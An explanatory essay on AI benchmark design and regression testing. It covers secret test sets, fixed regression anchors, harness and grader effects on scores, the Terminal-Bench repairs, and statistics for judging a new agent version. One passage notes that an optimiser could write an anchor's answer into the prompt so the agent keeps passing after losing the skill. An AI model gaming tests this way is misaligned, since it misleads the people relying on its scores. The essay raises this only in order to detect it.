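Keeping every question secret does not hide the format. The format of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, was public before Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, which scored far higher on the benchmark than its predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model only tied with two others on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The article suggests that Anthropic may have trained for ARC-AGI-3's style of puzzle, though it has no evidence that the company used the actual tasks.

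*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues), a 2026 NeurIPS paper, analyses this problem as a game. An evaluator wants models to be good at everything society needs but has tests for only some of it. A developer wants the highest score. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator keeps the list secret and draws one task from it at random, the developer's best strategy is to train for every task it thinks might be on the list. These may include tasks the evaluator has no test for, so an evaluator with limited knowledge can encourage broader training by revealing less.

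The result depends on what the developer believes. The loss to society is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the real importance of each task. *B* is the largest possible difference between any two models on any one task, and the distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A developer who expects only grid puzzles will train only for those, even if the evaluator chooses the test tasks at random.

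Each test also reveals something about the next. Suppose *N* different tasks matter, the evaluator uses *k* of them per round, and the developer learns which ones after each round. If the developer's initial beliefs match the tasks' real importance, the loss after *t* rounds is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 400 tasks and ten per round, this is 0.44*B* after five rounds. It exceeds *B*, the largest possible loss, from the fourteenth round, so there is no theoretical guarantee from then on. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the score noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of its average score is about 6 points with ten tasks and about 3 with forty.

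Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can counter the leak by continually adding tasks for neglected skills, which user complaints or audits might reveal. They simulated this with 400 tasks based on the answers of 48 models to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Eight underlying skills determined performance, and the evaluator could initially test only four. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator added no tasks for the neglected skills, but rose at first and then shrank if it did. Adding the tasks faster kept the loss lower.

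The developers in the simulation behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulation is not evidence about how companies respond to secret tests. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators often can't measure what a developer believes, and that secrecy reduces public accountability. Evaluators may also struggle to add tasks quickly enough. HELM, Stanford's public benchmark collection, gained only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

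## Regression tests that stay fixed

Fresh questions protect a benchmark from leaks, but they can't show a team whether its agent still does the work it did last month, because a drop in the score might only mean that the new questions are harder. For that, a team needs regression anchors, which stay the same from one version to the next. Suppose the contract-review engineer tells the agent to search every annex for renewal terms. The agent finds more of them, but the extra reading uses up its time, and it starts to miss liability caps in the main text. Its overall pass rate could still rise. If the team has kept some contracts whose liability caps the agent used to catch, it will see that the agent now misses them.

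In its guide for engineers, Anthropic distinguishes regression tests from capability tests. A capability test should start with a low pass rate because it consists of tasks the agent can't yet do reliably. Once the agent passes a task reliably, the task can "graduate" to the regression suite, where the pass rate should be near 100%, so that any decline suggests something is broken. In a training course, Anthropic recommends running the suite on a schedule and after every change to the agent's instructions or skills. It also recommends that the team responsible write a test for each incident in real use and keep it in the suite.

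A single pass is not enough to make a contract a good anchor. If the agent gets a contract right half the time, that contract has a 50% chance of qualifying after one run and a 50% chance of failing the next, even if nobody has changed the agent. Requiring five passes in a row reduces its chance of qualifying to about 3%.

The suite also needs cases in which the agent should do nothing. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that the model should answer from memory. Without them, the company might have ended up with a model that searched for almost everything. The contract team also needs agreements without a renewal term, to check that the new instruction doesn't cause false alarms.

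### What has to stay the same

A drop in score on the anchors counts against a new version only if the test itself has not changed. The team has to keep everything in this table the same except the part it is deliberately changing, which may be the model, a prompt or some other part of the harness.

| What to keep the same | A change that could move the score of an unchanged agent |
|---|---|
| Cases | The team swaps ten short contracts for long ones |
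| Reference answers | A lawyer reverses an earlier verdict |
| Grader code | The required overlap between quoted passages rises from 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Judge model and prompt | A provider updates the judge model without changing its name |
| Harness | The agent loses a search tool |
| Time limits and computing resources | The limit per contract falls from 20 minutes to 10 |
| Number of attempts | The team reports the best of three attempts instead of the first |

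Some of these changes have large effects. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

Leaving out cases makes a smaller difference, but readers may not notice it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. On all 500, its score could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

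Time limits can make a slow agent look incapable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench with two harnesses. Under the normal time limits, the model scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with the benchmark's standard harness. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared.

Memory and processing power also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model with the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no resource limits than with strictly enforced ones. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and the rest from approaches that needed more memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the set-ups match. It also suspects, but has not measured, that pass rates vary with the time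 of day. A team should therefore run the current version and the candidate at the same time instead of comparing the candidate with last month's results.

Even with everything fixed, a single run can give a misleading score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The rule for combining attempts affects the score even more. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at each task, it scores about 98% when one success in three attempts is enough and 42% when all three must succeed.

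### How repairs to Terminal-Bench moved the scores

In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues found three types of fault, and some tasks had more than one:

- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task's tests required the agent to leave a database file exactly as it was, but its instructions didn't mention this.
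- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a web page.
- In 8 tasks, the time, memory or other resources were too tight for a correct solution to run reliably.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. Most scored higher on version 2.1, but the two weakest scored lower. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, according to the release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

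On the 28 repaired tasks, the average pass rate rose from 34.6% to 48.1%, which adds about 4.2 points to a score over all 89 tasks. Five tasks contributed 3.4 of those points, because their old tests had often rejected valid solutions. Repairs can also lower scores. On one typesetting task, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair because a broken set-up had let the old tests accept wrong answers.

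The 12.1-point gain probably includes some luck, since it is almost three times the average effect of the repairs and single runs vary by several points. The agent's results on the 61 unrepaired tasks would help separate luck from the effect of the repairs, because the repairs can't have caused any change there.

The agents ranked similarly on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. A buyer could therefore have used either version to see roughly which agents were stronger. But a developer who compared a new model's score on 2.1 with an older model's score on 2.0 could have mistaken the effect of the repairs for a model improvement of several points. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their harness-evolution experiments by using version 2.1 throughout.

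### Why a perfect score is the wrong requirement

Suppose the team has 200 anchors, and the current agent passes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all of them in one run is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 1.8\%$$

A rule that allows no failures would therefore reject a new version more than 98% of the time, even if that version were exactly as good as the current one. To pass all 200 anchors in 95% of runs, an agent would have to be 99.97% reliable on each.

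A better rule allows for chance failures. An unchanged agent fails four anchors on average, and eight or more in about 4.9% of runs. The team could accept up to seven failures and investigate any version with more. If a change lowered the pass rate on every anchor from 98% to 95%, the team would catch it 79% of the time.

The rule would usually miss a change that broke only one anchor, because the expected number of failures would rise only from four to five. The team should therefore also rerun each failed anchor three times and treat it as broken if it fails at least twice. These reruns would wrongly flag an anchor that the agent still passes 98% of the time in only about one in 850 cases, and would always flag one that it can no longer pass. The check is less reliable for partial damage. It has only a 25% chance of catching an anchor that the agent now passes half the time.

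Some failures are too serious to excuse as chance. If an anchor tests whether the agent keeps one client's terms out of another client's review, a 2% failure rate is a defect. The team can require the agent to pass a few such anchors on every one of many attempts, but first it has to make the agent reliable enough to do so.

These calculations assume that anchors fail independently, but a full disk or a slow server can make many fail at once. Before choosing a limit, the team should run the current version repeatedly and measure how much the number of failures varies.

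### Twelve losses and five gains

Now suppose the team runs the current version and a candidate on the same 200 anchors. The candidate fails 12 that the current version passes, and passes 5 that the current version fails. The sign test, which REUSE uses to look for gains, can also look for losses among these 17 differences. If the candidate were no worse, the chance of 12 or more losses would be at most

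$$\frac{\binom{17}{12}+\binom{17}{13}+\cdots+\binom{17}{17}}{2^{17}} = \frac{9402}{131072} \approx 0.072$$

The test is one-sided because the team is looking only for harm. The p-value of 0.072 is above the usual 5% threshold, but that does not show the candidate is safe. Its pass rate was 3.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of 0.5.

The team should hold the candidate back and read the 12 losses. If several share a cause, such as liability caps that the agent no longer reaches before its time runs out, the engineer should fix it regardless of the *p*-value. If the losses have nothing in common, the team should run both versions several more times on all 200 anchors and apply the test to each anchor's total passes. It shouldn't count every attempt separately, because attempts at the same contract are not independent.

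If the team knows from earlier runs that the current version passes each anchor 98% of the time, it would expect that version to fail 12 or more anchors in fewer than one run in 1,000. Twelve failures would then be strong evidence of harm, even though the sign test, which uses only these two runs, is inconclusive.

The team also has to rerun the current version for the comparison. If it chose the anchors because the current version had passed them, and compared the candidate with those old passes, the candidate could match the current version but never beat it. A team that repeats the test before every promotion must divide its error budget among the tests, as REUSE does.

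### Why anchors can't also be the sealed set

A team that checks its anchors every time before it promotes a version is using them to choose between versions, and its engineer has also read the failures and written fixes for them. The anchors have therefore become development data. A 98% pass rate on them is weak evidence of how the agent will do on new contracts, especially since the team picked them because the agent could already pass them.

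This can make the anchors less sensitive to damage, though they can still reveal it. If an optimiser writes the answer to one anchor into the prompt, the agent can keep passing that anchor after it has lost the general skill. The team can check for this by running the agent on other development contracts that require the same skill.

When the team retires a sealed set, it can turn the set's contracts into anchors, but it can't use an anchor as a sealed case later.

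### Replacing a faulty or outdated anchor

An anchor can be wrong from the start or become outdated. For example, the company might start accepting automatic 12-month renewals, which would make some of the lawyers' verdicts obsolete. The danger is that the team removes an anchor just because a promising new version fails it.

To guard against this, the team needs evidence of a fault that doesn't depend on the candidate's answer. For a coding task, it can rerun the reference solution. If that now fails, the agent is not the problem. For a contract, a second lawyer can review the anchor without knowing which versions passed. AI reviewers can help find suspect cases, but their findings need checking. Buchanan and colleagues' automated audit of Terminal-Bench flagged 71.4% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, but only 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were repaired. These figures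 may overstate the audit's accuracy, because the maintainers used it when they decided what to repair.

The type of repair determines how much work follows. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* divides changes into three types, which correspond to the three parts of a version number such as 4.0.0:

| Part of the number that rises | What changed | What happens to earlier results | Contract example |
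|---|---|---|---|
| First | The task or the agent's environment | Run the agents again | A contract gains a missing annex |
| Second | The grader | Grade the saved answers again | A lawyer corrects a verdict |
| Third | Details that don't affect the score | Keep the results | Someone fixes a typing error in the notes |

Regrading saved answers is much cheaper than rerunning the agents. It is also the best way to handle a change of judge. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that the same answers can get different scores when another model replaces the judge. If the old judge passes 196 of 200 saved reviews and the new one passes 188, the 4-percentage-point drop comes entirely from the change of judge.

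Terminal-Bench also allows maintainers to keep earlier results when they pin a software dependency to a particular version. This is safe only if the dependency did not change between the earlier runs.

When a task's instructions and tests disagree, the team has to decide which to correct. The Chinese company Z.ai, which had repaired some of the same Terminal-Bench tasks earlier, added the tests' hidden requirements to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because extra instructions can give away part of the answer. For an anchor, changing the tests also lets the team regrade saved answers without rerunning the agent.

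After a repair, the team should run the current version and the candidate on both the old anchors and the new ones. If the candidate does worse only on the new set, the replacements may be harder for it in particular or for every version, and the current version's results help to show which. The team then records which anchors changed, why, who approved the change and how far each version's score moved, and keeps the old files so anyone can repeat the comparison.

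A public benchmark may need to drop tasks that a regression suite should keep. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and fixed 19 in version 4.0, released by late August 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). Two of the eight were "saturated", meaning every latest-generation model solved them in all five attempts. Such tasks can't help a buyer choose between those models, but a developer could use them to check that the next version of its model hasn't lost an old skill.

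### Comparing scores from different versions of a test

Testing companies have long had to compare people who took different versions of an exam. One solution, common-item linking, is to include some of the same questions in both. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives an example with two 100-question forms that share 20 questions. Group A averages 72% on Form 1, and Group B averages 77% on Form 2. On the shared questions, Group A averages 65% and Group B 75%. Group B appears to be 10 points stronger but scored only 5 points higher overall, which suggests that Form 2 is about 5 points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification of the methods that testing companies use, but it shows why they need the shared questions, since the overall averages alone would make Form 2 look easier.

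The method works only if the shared questions represent both versions of the test, as Moses (2025) stresses in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*. Suppose the contract team replaces 40 of its 200 anchors after the change in renewal policy. It can compare old and new agents on the 160 that remain, even if it can no longer run the old agents. But if the 40 replaced anchors all concerned renewals, the comparison doesn't measure how well the agents handle renewals.

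AI developers can often take a more direct approach and give both versions of a test to the same models. When people take both versions, the testing time doubles, and tiredness or practice can affect the second score. A model doesn't tire, and it can't learn from the first test if the team clears its memory. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models in this way to put separately analysed groups of questions on one scale.

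The 19 agents that took both versions of Terminal-Bench provide such a link. Buchanan and colleagues fitted the line

$$\text{score on 2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{score on 2.0}$$

with both scores in percentage points. An agent that scored 60% on version 2.0 would therefore be expected to score about 64.5% on version 2.1. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line, so the formula can be badly wrong for a particular agent. Moses notes that a true conversion between test versions should work equally well for every subgroup. The Terminal-Bench repairs were unlikely to meet that standard, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and repairing a hard task does little for an agent too weak to solve it.

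A new version of a test can also widen the measured gaps between models, which distorts estimates of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Costa compared METR's results for seven models on two versions of its test. If one model's task length was double another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 2.6. A forecaster who combined old and new results without correcting for this could mistake part of the increase for faster progress.

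Seven models are too few to measure the stretch precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the slope between two versions would take 23 to 31 shared models, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. Costa recommends choosing shared models or questions to cover the full range of old scores, and allowing for uncertainty in both the old and new results.
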